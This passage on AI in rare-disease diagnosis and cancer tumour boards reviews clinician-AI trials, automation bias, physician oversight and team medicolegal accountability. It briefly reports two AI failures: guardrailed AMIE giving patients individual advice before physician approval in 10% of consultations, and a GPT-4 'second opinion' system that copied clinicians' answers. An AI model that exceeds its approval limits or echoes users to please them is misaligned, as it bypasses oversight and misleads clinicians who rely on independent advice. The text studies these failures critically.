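A rare genetic disease is a better test because later evidence can confirm the diagnosis. The baby with CPS1 deficiency had two variants in one gene, regardless of what his doctors first thought. Researchers can give software the information available at the start and check whether it reaches the same diagnosis that clinicians eventually confirmed.

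Much of this software combines a patient's variants with the phenotype, the observable features of the illness. Clinicians or software record these features in standard terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes several such programs. Exomiser filters variants by how common they are and how damaging they look, then ranks the genes by how well their known effects match the patient's phenotype. LIRICAL estimates how strongly each feature counts for or against each disease and calculates a posterior probability, much as a laboratory does when it classifies a variant.

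A program that appears to diagnose from the genome depends heavily on the phenotype, which a clinician records after examining the patient. *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* tested Exomiser on 134 patients with rare retinal diseases of known genetic cause. Exomiser ranked the right variant first in 74% of patients when given both the variants and the phenotype, but in only 3% when given the variants alone. The sequencing data were the same both times, so the improvement came entirely from the phenotype.

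The phenotype alone is also much less informative than the phenotype and genome together. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* compared LLMs with Exomiser, run without genetic data, on 5,213 cases. Exomiser ranked the correct disease first in 35.5% of cases and in its top ten in 58.5%, compared with 23.6% and 36.8% for the best LLM, OpenAI's o1-preview. These cases covered many more diseases than the retinal study, so the drop from 74% to 35.5% does not measure exactly how much the genome adds. o1-preview is also an old model, so its results do not show what LLMs can do now.

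DeepRare is an agent that extracts the phenotype, ranks variants and searches guidelines and genetic databases. *AI agents in clinical practice*, an overview of the research, reports that it was 70.6% accurate in 3,604 patients. The overview does not separate patients with genetic data from those with only a list of features. Accuracy differs greatly between these groups, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for either one, and it does not show that DeepRare is three times as accurate as o1-preview.

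The overview also reports that clinicians reviewed 50 complex cases and agreed with DeepRare 95.2% of the time on "validity and traceability". The clinicians must have counted something other than whole cases, perhaps individual statements or ratings, because 47 of 50 cases would be 94% and 48 would be 96%. Their agreement is encouraging for anyone who has to check DeepRare's work, but a diagnosis can still be wrong when the reasoning behind it is clear and well sourced.

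Newer systems use more of the evidence that a precision medicine team would. *RareCollab* (2026) describes a system that combines DNA, RNA, the phenotype and published literature. The system also looks for pairs of different variants in the same gene, like those in the baby with CPS1 deficiency.

DiagAI ranks variants by how damaging they seem, how well the gene fits the phenotype, and rules about inheritance and sequencing quality. *Integration of Machine Learning-Based Pathogenicity Prediction and Phenotype Matching Improves Variant Prioritization* reports a test by DiagAI's developers on 966 adults with unexplained kidney disease, 196 of whom had a confirmed genetic diagnosis. DiagAI's shortlist contained the responsible variant for 94.9% of those 196.

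The 94.9% is for a shortlist from which a scientist still has to choose, so it is not comparable with the share of cases in which Exomiser ranked the right answer first. It also excludes the other 770 patients, about 80% of the total. Some of them may have a genetic disease that nobody has identified, and others may have no genetic disease. The figure does not show whether a shortlist would help these patients or lead the team to investigate a harmless variant.

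Even a confirmed diagnosis is not completely independent of software, because laboratories count computer predictions as evidence. A new program that has learned from similar data will tend to find the variants that existing programs made easy to confirm and miss the ones they missed. To test for this, researchers could run the new program on unsolved cases, record its answers, and wait for independent evidence, such as a laboratory experiment or an affected relative.

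## What happens when clinicians and AI decide together

In concordance studies, the AI system and the board make their decisions separately. In practice, a hospital would usually have clinicians read the AI's advice before anyone acted on it, in the hope that the clinicians and the AI would catch each other's errors. If that works, they should do better together than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity.

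Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found favourable results in 86%, although some of these concerned only speed or whether users liked the system. They also cite an earlier analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can help clinicians but that full complementarity, where the pair outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone, is uncommon. The two findings are compatible because a pair can do better than the clinician alone but worse than the AI alone.

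### 728 cancer patients in Ukraine

*Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* (Ivashchuk and Hovornyan, 2026) followed patients with newly diagnosed cancer between 2023 and 2025. At four regional cancer hospitals, the tumour board alone decided the diagnosis and plan for 226 patients, an AI system alone for 206, and the two together for 147. For another 149 patients, a single doctor from a general or rural hospital used the AI system without a board.

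The system selects the guideline recommendations that fit the patient's record, and an LLM writes a plan from them. The same LLM then scores how well the plan fits the guideline and the patient, and the system withholds any plan that scores below 80%. In the combined group, the board and the AI system each reached a conclusion, and the case went back to the board if they disagreed.

| | Board only | AI only | Board and AI |
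|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at the start | 226 | 206 | 147 |
| Patients followed up at six months | 203 | 197 | 129 |
| Diagnosis had changed | 37 (18.2%) | 39 (19.8%) | 16 (12.4%) |
| Plan had changed | 51 (25.1%) | 45 (22.8%) | 20 (15.5%) |
| Diagnosis or plan had changed | 57 (28.1%) | 48 (24.3%) | 19 (14.7%) |
| Preparation time, minutes | 21.3 | 19.7 | 26.9 |
| Decision time, minutes | 15.6 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
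| Total time as reported, minutes | 36.9 | 22.4 | 29.2 |

The gap between 28.1% and 14.7% is probably too large to be due to chance. A plausible explanation is that a board that knows when the AI system disagrees can tell which cases deserve a second look. The gap between the board and AI alone could be due to chance.

The main weakness is that Ivashchuk and Hovornyan do not say how they allocated patients to the groups. They do not describe any randomisation or compare the groups by type or stage of cancer. If simpler cases went to the combined group, fewer plans would have changed there regardless of what the AI system contributed.

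The exclusions also make the results hard to apply elsewhere. The study left out patients over 60, those with a moderate or severe second illness, those whose cancer had returned, and those who had doubts about AI or whose families did. The average age was under 38, which is very young for a study in which lung cancer was the most common disease. The study included few patients with complex disease, for whom board meetings seem to matter most.

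By six months, the researchers had lost 10% of the board's patients, 4% of the AI system's and 12% of the combined group's. Some withdrew or moved away, and others left because they now met an exclusion criterion. Relapse was one of those criteria, so the count may have missed patients whose cancer came back and who needed a new plan. Still, the missing patients probably don't explain the result. Even if all 18 missing from the combined group had changed plans and none of the 23 missing from the board's group had, the two groups' rates would only have become equal, at about 25%.

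A new scan, a side effect or the patient's wishes can also change a plan that was right when the board made it, while a bad plan that nobody revisits counts as a success. Doctors may have been more reluctant to alter a plan that both the board and the AI system had supported, which would lower the rate of change without improving care. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan did not analyse why plans changed, and they report no survival or complication rates.

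Some of the study's numbers can't be right. The combined group has 19 patients whose diagnosis or plan changed but 20 whose plan changed, so the first number should be at least 20. The total time should equal preparation time plus decision time, but it does so only for the board. The total should be 21.8 minutes for the AI-only group and 31.8 for the combined group. With the corrected total, adding AI saves the board 14% of its time, not the 21% that the study reports.

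Decisions in the combined group also took oddly little time, 4.9 minutes against 15.6 for the board alone, even though the board still had to reach its own conclusion, compare it with the AI system's and sometimes discuss the case again. Perhaps the members saw the AI's plan early and mostly agreed with it, in which case the two conclusions were not independent. The paper also names GPT-5.1 Thinking as the model, but OpenAI released it in November 2025, after the researchers had stopped collecting the boards' reports, so other models presumably produced most or all of the plans.

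The AI system's errors might matter most for the doctors who decided alone, since they had no board to consult. Before using the system, all 37 took more than half an hour to choose a plan. After six months, about two-thirds took less. But the study does not report how often those patients' plans later changed, so it does not show whether the faster decisions were right.

### A board that saw the advice last

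A head and neck cancer board at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany, discussed 17 patients as usual and reached a decision on each before seeing recommendations from two small LLMs running on an ordinary laptop. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* that the ethics committee required this order. The committee allowed the board to change its recommendation only if an LLM had raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

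The board made a substantial change in one of the 17 cases. One LLM, gemma-3-12b, flagged an unexpected finding on a staging scan that nobody had followed up, and the board added a follow-up examination. With so few patients, the true rate of such changes could be between nearly zero and 29%. The help was also modest, since the LLM caught a missed follow-up and did not propose a better treatment.

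The members caught many errors in the advice. They marked recommendations as potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings for gemma-3-12b and 17% for gpt-oss-20b. Some recommendations confused a biopsy with surgery to remove the tumour. Others didn't account for radiotherapy the patient had already had, although it was in the documents. Both models are small, and larger ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

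The experiment shows that a full board of specialists who have already reached a decision can reject bad advice and use a good reminder. It doesn't show how the same board would respond if it read the advice first, or how one tired doctor would respond.

### When the pair does worse than the AI

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to an LLM improved physicians' reasoning on written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with the LLM and 74% with their usual references, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians gained almost nothing from access to the LLM, even though the LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

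Other trials found larger gains. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* mentions one in which an LLM improved physicians' scores on treatment decisions, but physicians using the LLM did not outscore the LLM alone.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the written cases from the 2024 trial but customised GPT-4 to work with the clinician. The system produced its own analysis, compared it with the clinician's and listed where they agreed and disagreed. Of the 70 physicians, 43 answered on their own before consulting it, and their scores rose from 75% to 82%. The other 27 had its analysis from the start and scored 85%. The AI system alone scored 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%). The trial gives no sign that working with clinicians improved the AI system's results, but it doesn't show that it worsened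 them either, because the system's lead over the clinician-AI pairs was not statistically significant.

Simple arithmetic shows how a reviewer can lower the accuracy of a good AI system:

accuracy after review = AI accuracy + errors corrected − right answers overturned

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI system's errors but overturns 5% of its right answers. If the system is right in 70 of 100 cases, the reviewer corrects 12 errors and overturns 3.5 right answers on average, so accuracy rises to 78.5%. If the system is right in 90 of 100 cases, the same reviewer corrects 4 errors and overturns 4.5 right answers, so accuracy falls to 89.5%. Accuracy falls in the second case because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn.

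This does not yet justify removing the reviewer. The trials used written cases in which someone had already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts, and a clinician's main advantage over the AI system may be in those two tasks. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. A reviewer who stops one fatal error is worth having even if they also overturn five right answers, as long as those changes do no harm.

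### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead one to reject it. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in the advice and seeing who notices.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect, but very experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

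A hospital probably wouldn't accept an error rate of 12 in 40, so the experiment doesn't predict how many errors would get through in practice. A better system would make fewer errors, but its users would also have more reason to stop looking for them.

Training doesn't remove the problem. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult the model, and about 70% did. The group given advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower than the group given advice without errors.

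This comparison mixes two effects, because the second group was misled and also missed out on good advice. Separating them requires a group that gets no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that had such a baseline, and wrong advice reduced accuracy below the level reached with no advice.

Some apparent deference to AI is coincidence, because the same cases are hard for both doctors and AI systems. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this in 260 spoken consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant generated suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time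 if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

Only the 17-point difference could be automation bias, and in a trial this small it could also be chance. Overall, the assistant did more good than harm. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without. However, the doctors without it weren't allowed any reference materials, and the paper lists the company that makes the assistant among its author affiliations.

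Warning physicians when AI advice could be wrong may improve their diagnostic reasoning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three LLMs from different model families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial tested both cues together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error, and it could turn green for a mistake they all share.

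### Advice before or after the clinician's own judgement

Everett and colleagues randomly assigned physicians either to see the AI's analysis first or to write down their own answers before consulting it. Total scores did not differ significantly, but the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient.

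That favours showing the advice first, at least when the advice is good. The AI system in this trial outscored unaided clinicians, so following it usually helped, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice. Everett and colleagues suspect that clinicians find advice more persuasive before they have formed a view, which is an advantage only when the advice is right.

Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it seems to have copied from them. In a sample of these cases, the AI system's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI system went first and had no answers to copy, its list included all three of a matched clinician's diagnoses 3% of the time. LLM training often rewards answers that people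 like, and people like agreement, so the AI system's second opinion partly repeated the physician's own.

This error would be easy to make with the BRCA2 patient. Suppose her oncologist gives an AI system the whole file and adds that the variant is likely pathogenic and that he plans to offer olaparib. The file includes the counsellor's letter, but the oncologist's comments could still bias the system towards his view. If its answer matches his, he will probably feel more confident, although he has learned nothing new.

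A hospital can avoid both kinds of influence by having the board and the AI system each record a conclusion from the same file without seeing the other's. The board would then compare the two and reopen the case if they differed. This takes slightly longer, and members may be reluctant to reopen a decision they have just announced. The Mainz board reopened a decision only once, but it had been told to change its mind only for a clear oversight. The combined group in Ukraine worked in roughly this way and had the fewest changed plans, but the study describes no random allocation, so it can't show that the arrangement was the reason.

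### AMIE and the physician who must approve

Google has tested a version of its medical AI system, AMIE, that may not give a patient any diagnosis or advice until a physician approves it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues call this version guardrailed AMIE in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). The system interviews the patient by text, lists possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow the list. A separate agent checks every message for individual medical advice and rewrites any that contain it. AMIE then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient.

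A primary care physician reads these later, alongside the full transcript. The physician can edit almost everything, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. This is "AI recommends" on the scale of five arrangements, because nothing takes effect unless the physician acts.

The researchers tested AMIE with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories under the same restrictions. The overseeing physicians did not know who or what had written each draft.

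AMIE's most likely diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. Overseeing AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. AMIE mostly followed the restrictions, but in 10% of consultations it gave patients individual advice before any physician had approved it.

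Reviewers' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnosis in four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. When an early-career physician wrote the draft, edits improved the diagnosis in 12 scenarios, which would be expected if weaker drafts leave more to correct. Some of the reductions in AMIE's quality may have been minor, because reviewers often shortened its notes, for example by cutting its reasons for the list of diagnoses, and a rater could mark down the shorter note even if the diagnosis was the same.

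Reviewers had much less chance of noticing what AMIE had failed to ask. Each scenario had ten warning signs that a good history should cover, and AMIE covered 64% of them, more than either human group. About a third of the warning signs were therefore missing from the transcript. A physician who read every word would find no contradiction, just as a second laboratory scientist finds none in a file that lacks the family history. The physician can get the missing answers only through a follow-up consultation, and has to suspect that something is missing before asking for one.

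Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians, because few are used to taking a history by text without being allowed to give advice. Actors also played the patients, and no one's health depended on the reviewer's decision.

### Loss of skill

These trials measure how well clinicians do while they have the AI system. They don't show how well those clinicians would do without it after a year of use. This matters because a reviewer who has lost the skill to make a diagnosis will find it harder to notice a wrong one.

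Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the workload may have contributed to the drop. The result also may not carry over to precision medicine, because spotting a growth on a screen is a very different skill from reconciling a variant report with a family tree.

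The evidence on reasoning with LLMs is thinner. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may accept the model's answer too early and stop generating possible diagnoses themselves, but the warnings it cites come largely from viewpoint and survey papers. The worry is still reasonable, because today's specialists learned to spot badly classified variants by classifying many themselves, and their successors may only ever approve a machine's classifications. Hospitals could have trainees work through some cases without AI and periodically check how everyone performs without it.

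### What effective oversight needs

Strong and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A hospital can easily name a reviewer, but the reviewer also needs certain working conditions to catch anything. (Whether it is fair to blame one who lacked them is a separate matter.)

Reviewers need enough time to form a judgement. Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 60% as long as a full text consultation, so even fairly light oversight takes considerable time. A breast cancer board with two or three minutes per patient can't reconstruct the reasoning behind a recommendation, especially if the text is long. In Mainz, gemma-3-12b wrote a median of 256 words per case despite a limit of 100, while the board's own recommendations had a median of 20. A hospital that uses all the time AI saves to see more patients will probably leave clinicians no time to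 check the AI's recommendations.

Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the AI system. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably prevent this and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation comes from the same system as the error, so the BRCA2 patient's oncologist would learn more from the counsellor's letter than from a longer account of why the variant is likely pathogenic. Reviewers should have the original reports, a list of what the summary leaves out and, ideally, a colleague who has met the patient.

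Checking each part of an integrated diagnosis requires the relevant expertise. An oncologist can tell whether a patient is well enough for chemotherapy but usually can't tell whether a laboratory experiment tested the right variant. The person who signs the diagnosis may therefore be approving several conclusions they could not check. It would be better for a clinical scientist to review the variant, a pathologist the tissue and a counsellor the family history, and for someone to check that the conclusion fits all three. The general practitioners and surgeons in Ukraine who worked without a board had nobody to share the checking with.

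Finally, reviewers need the power to refuse, and refusing must not be much harder than approving. If approving takes one click but refusing requires a written justification and delays the clinic, tired reviewers will approve. AMIE's interface lets the physician choose a follow-up consultation instead, but a hospital would have to provide the appointments. Specialist nurses also lack this power if they are allowed to object but the surgeons talk over them.

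A hospital could test its oversight the way the researchers did, by planting errors in simulated cases and counting how many its reviewers catch. The planted errors should include omissions, such as a missing family history, because a reviewer who is good at spotting false statements may still not notice what is missing. The approval rate alone would not show whether oversight works, since reviewers who accept 98% of recommendations could be working with an excellent AI system or approving its recommendations without reading them.

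## Accountability in a team without AI

When a reviewer misses an error, the reviewer may be held accountable, as may the person who made the error or the hospital that gave the reviewer two minutes per patient. Teams had to resolve such cases long before they used AI, and the courts have given them little help.

### Five kinds of responsibility

Suppose the woman with the BRCA2 variant takes olaparib, becomes severely anaemic (a known side effect) and needs blood transfusions. This time, the counsellor sent her findings to the oncologist and the laboratory, which belongs to another hospital. The oncologist never opened his copy. The laboratory's copy went to an old electronic mailbox that nobody reads. A records manager at the woman's hospital had known for months that letters were going there and had done nothing. The clinical scientist knew none of this and reported the variant as likely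 pathogenic.

Someone who asks who is responsible could mean any of five things.

| Kind of responsibility | What it depends on | Who bears it here |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Whether the harm would have happened without the person's act or omission | The scientist, the oncologist and the manager |
| Moral blame | Whether the person knew or should have known, and could have acted differently | Mainly the manager |
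| Answering to a professional regulator | Whether a registered professional met the profession's standards | The oncologist |
| Legal liability | Whether someone was negligent, and who has to pay for it | The hospital that employs the oncologist and the manager |
| Putting things right | Who can correct the record and warn others | The laboratory |

The scientist contributed to the harm but did nothing wrong. The manager acted wrongly but is probably not on a professional register, so no regulator can act. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, can investigate the oncologist whether or not the woman sues, because it assesses his fitness to practise, not her losses. If she sues, the hospital will normally pay, since employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence. The laboratory is less at fault than the hospital, but it must correct its report and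 alert anyone testing her relatives.

### The problem of many hands

Each person in this case can say that someone else was responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

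Thompson argues that the two usual solutions distort the idea of responsibility. Hierarchical responsibility puts the blame on whoever is in charge, which here might be a medical director who had never heard of the mailbox. Collective responsibility spreads the blame over the whole group, so a radiologist who read the woman's scans correctly would share it with the manager. Thompson prefers to judge people individually, by whether they contributed to the outcome and did so willingly, meaning without compulsion or ignorance.

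These criteria clear the scientist, who had no way of knowing about the letter, but count against the manager. The oncologist is harder to judge. He didn't know about it either, but only because he didn't open his post. He is to blame only if he should have known, which depends on what his job was. If the hospital had told oncologists that the laboratory would deal with all family findings, he would have a much better excuse.

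Sometimes no individual meets the criteria. If the hospital had not given anyone the job of passing family findings to the laboratory, everyone could have done their work properly and the woman would still have been harmed. The fault would then lie in how the hospital divided the work, and the people who divided it would be the ones to question.

### Duties to a patient the doctor has never met

A patient who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm her), breached it and thereby caused her injury. Her own oncologist clearly owes her this duty, but it is less clear that a pathologist who spoke about her case for a minute at a meeting does too.

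Australian experts discussed accountability in cancer teams at a workshop in 2007, after clinicians had said that legal uncertainty might put them off team meetings. *Medicolegal implications of a multidisciplinary approach to cancer care* (Evans, Zorbas and colleagues, 2008), which published the workshop's recommendations, concluded that anyone who contributes to a team's treatment recommendation shares responsibility for it, within their own area of expertise. They could be liable even if they never met the patient. An oncologist who advises on chemotherapy that a colleague is giving at another hospital is liable for that advice. On the same reasoning, a radiologist on the BRCA2 patient's board would be responsible for what he said about her scans but not for the classification of her variant.

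These recommendations are the consensus of a workshop, not law. Evans and colleagues knew of no case, in Australia or elsewhere, in which a patient had sued a team for negligence instead of individual clinicians or hospitals. Studdert (2008), in the accompanying legal analysis *Can liability rules keep pace with best practice?*, admits that nobody yet knew how courts would treat team decisions. He advises every member to assume that taking part creates responsibilities to the patient. The standard would be what a competent peer would have done in the same position with the same information.

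*Medicolegal Considerations in Multidisciplinary Cancer Care* (2020) still describes the precedent as limited, and Gardner and Wang (2023), in *Medicolegal issues associated with multidisciplinary teams*, say that no legal proceedings had conclusively tested the risks. Both papers rely on analogous cases. In one, from New South Wales in 1980, an orthopaedic surgeon asked a neurosurgeon for a second opinion on a woman's spinal condition. The neurosurgeon delayed seeing her, and she was paraplegic by the time he did. The court held that he had owed her a duty of care because he knew that the danger to her spinal cord depended partly on his advice. In a more recent American case about informal advice between doctors, the court asked whether the doctor giving the advice could foresee that someone would rely on it. A tumour board exists to give advice that someone will rely on, so both cases suggest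 that its members owe a duty of care.

Evans and colleagues take the absence of lawsuits as a sign that teams carry little legal risk, but it could also mean that patients rarely find out who was at the meeting.

Many doctors don't realise that they may be individually liable for decisions made in team meetings. A survey of doctors who attended 18 cancer meetings at four Australian hospitals received 136 replies, a 91% response rate. Only 48% of respondents believed they were individually liable. That share was 58% for meetings the patient attended and 37% for meetings where doctors only discussed the case, although a doctor's duty to the patient doesn't depend on whether the patient is present. Most respondents (73%) wanted more education about their legal responsibilities. The survey covered only one country and didn't measure whether doctors who knew about their liability behaved differently.

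### Whether agreement protects anyone

Unlike a company, a team is not a legal person, so courts look at what each member did. Agreeing on a decision still helps protect the members in practice. Under British law, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported the same decision, and a patient will find it harder to discredit ten specialists than one.

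This protection depends on the information the specialists had. If the BRCA2 patient's board unanimously recommends olaparib without seeing the counsellor's letter, its agreement shows that reasonable experts would have done the same with the same information, but it doesn't excuse whoever should have supplied the letter. Evans and colleagues expect most complaints and claims to come from wrong information going into the meeting or wrong communication of the plan afterwards, and a vote doesn't prevent either problem.

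Not holding a team meeting can be legally riskier than holding one. Studdert explains that a new practice tends to raise the risk of liability at first, but once it becomes normal, the risk comes from not using it. He thought team care had probably already become the standard for breast cancer in parts of Australia, so a hospital that could organise meetings might be sued for failing to do so. The patient would have to prove that a meeting would have changed the outcome, which would be difficult because there was little evidence that meetings improve care. In British vascular surgery, though, failure to involve a team early was already one of the main causes of successful claims.

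### Silence and dissent

Members who disagree with a decision but keep quiet, as most doctors in the Australian survey had done, take a legal risk. Gardner and Wang warn that unless the notes record a member's dissent or abstention, a lawyer could argue that everyone who took part supported the plan.

Evans and colleagues recommend that the treatment plan record any dissenting view and that the patient be told about it. The notes should also name everyone who contributed, and people who only observed should not share responsibility. Gardner and Wang add that members should abstain from questions outside their expertise and have their abstentions recorded.

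The accountability of a member who could have contributed but said nothing is less clear. A specialist nurse who knows that the patient dreads chemotherapy is still a participant, even if only the surgeons spoke. Studdert advises members to speak up wherever their expertise is relevant and to say so if the information is insufficient, because meetings do not decide by majority vote. On this view, a relevant expert's silence could be a failure of care. But that would be harsh on a junior member whom the chair never invited to speak, and a hospital that tolerates such meetings should share the blame.

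Recording an objection may not be enough either if a team member foresees serious harm. Gardner and Wang interpret the neurosurgeon's case as partly about a failure to step in and prevent damage.

All of this depends on accurate notes. After an inquest that examined poor communication in a team, an Australian coroner recommended that a suitably experienced clinician take the notes or check them before they go out. In British cancer teams, administrators usually take the notes, and they may not be able to tell a passing doubt from a serious objection.

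### What the treating clinician cannot hand over

According to Evans and colleagues, the treating clinician keeps several duties whatever the team decides. They must make sure that the meeting has all the relevant information and that the information is accurate. Afterwards, they must make sure that someone explains the recommended plan to the patient, including its risks, benefits and alternatives, and must not start treatment until the patient agrees. The final plan then goes into the patient's record and to their general practitioner.

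Colleagues can do some of the work involved. A nurse, for instance, may ask the patient beforehand for consent to discuss her case, but the treating clinician remains responsible for making sure this is done properly. In 2004, a New South Wales tribunal ruled that a health service had breached privacy principles by sharing a patient's psychological history with her cancer clinicians without her consent. A treating clinician may therefore have to present a case without information that the patient has asked them to leave out.

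The GMC's 2013 guidance, since replaced, said that doctors were not accountable to the GMC for the decisions and actions of other clinicians. That would protect the BRCA2 patient's oncologist if the laboratory made a mistake he could not have noticed, but not if he failed to pass on the counsellor's letter. The Australian recommendations would make the missing letter his responsibility even if he had never received it, which seems fair only if he could have found out that it existed.

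### Counsellors, laboratory scientists and data scientists

The Australian recommendations cover all health professionals who contribute, not just doctors. A genetic counsellor can also be liable for explaining a result wrongly. *From Genetics to Genomics* (2020), an American article on liability, says that the laboratory usually makes the first decision about a variant, but a court may also examine what the physician or counsellor told the patient. It adds that a court should judge them on what was known at the time, though a variant's importance always looks clearer in hindsight.

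The sanctions a British genetic counsellor can face depend on which register she is on. If the HCPC strikes her off, she can no longer legally call herself a clinical scientist. If the Academy for Healthcare Science removes her from its register, she could still legally call herself a genetic counsellor, though employers would probably be reluctant to hire her.

The laboratory scientist is accountable for the classification and the wording of the report. Her duty to patients after the report has gone out is less clear. One laboratory geneticist quoted in *Reinterpretation, reclassification, and its downstream effects* (2019) thought that downgrading a variant from pathogenic to uncertain could be a "calamity", like missing a mutation altogether, but saw a downgrade from uncertain to benign as new insight. A downgrade from pathogenic can mean that a patient has had unnecessary treatment or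 surgery. According to *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation* (2025), no law explicitly requires laboratories to reinterpret old results routinely, and courts have not held anyone liable for failing to do so.

An unregistered data scientist has the least formal accountability. Suppose his software filters out a harmful variant because he set a threshold wrongly. His employer can discipline or dismiss him, but no regulator can strike him off, and he could start a similar job elsewhere the next week. A patient could try to sue him personally, though she would normally sue his employer, which has the money. The clinical scientist who signed the report could have to answer to her regulator for a filter she didn't write and may not have been able to check. A laboratory can reduce this unfairness by naming a registered person who understands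 the software and has the power to stop its use.

### Williams v. Quest Diagnostics

*Belser v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc* (2020) shows how hard it can be to hold anyone liable. According to the final judgment of the US District Court for the District of South Carolina, a boy began having seizures in December 2005, at about four months old. His neurologist, Timothy Livingston, suspected Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy usually caused by variants in the SCN1A gene. In December 2006, the boy started taking carbamazepine, which doctors are supposed to avoid in Dravet syndrome. Livingston thought it was the best option because other drugs had failed and the diagnosis was uncertain.

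John Shoffner, a clinical geneticist in another state, ordered an SCN1A test from the laboratory Athena Diagnostics. In June 2007, Athena reported a variant of unknown significance. According to the District Court's 2018 order, the report strongly recommended testing both parents, free of charge. Most variants that cause Dravet syndrome are new in the child, so finding that neither parent had this one would have been evidence that it caused the disease.

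Athena faxed and mailed the report to Shoffner, who later could not remember reading it. Shoffner's partner, who saw the boy that July, said she had never seen the report. Livingston said the same, and his file contained no copy. He kept increasing the carbamazepine, and the boy died after a seizure in January 2008.

His mother, Amy Williams, first learned of the result in 2014, when a genetic counsellor asked Athena for the report and found that the laboratory now considered the variant pathogenic. The laboratory had classified it that way on an internal list since April 2009. Athena issued a revised report in January 2015, and the following year Williams sued Athena and its parent companies in a case that did not name the doctors.

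South Carolina allows at most six years for a malpractice claim against a licensed health care provider, and more than eight had passed since the report. In *Williams v. Quest* (2018), the state's Supreme Court ruled four to one that a laboratory testing a patient at a doctor's request is such a provider. The dissenting judge objected that the laboratory never treats patients face to face. After the ruling, Williams could succeed only by showing that the mistake was administrative, such as a failure to update a database, because a mistake of professional judgement would count as malpractice and the deadline for that claim had passed.

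Her expert Robert Cook-Deegan, a professor who studies genome policy, argued that this was the mistake. As evidence for the pathogenic classification, Athena's list cited a 2007 paper published three months before the boy's report. Three of its authors worked at Athena. The laboratory's witnesses replied that in 2007 only one other patient was known to have the variant, and nobody had confirmed that patient's paternity, so it was not certain that the variant was new in that child. The defence expert Nancy Spinner, who ran a hospital genetics laboratory, thought "uncertain" was the right classification at the time. According to The DNA Exchange's *What A Mess* (2020), a commentary by the genetic counsellor Robert Resta, most specialists who had given an opinion agreed with her.

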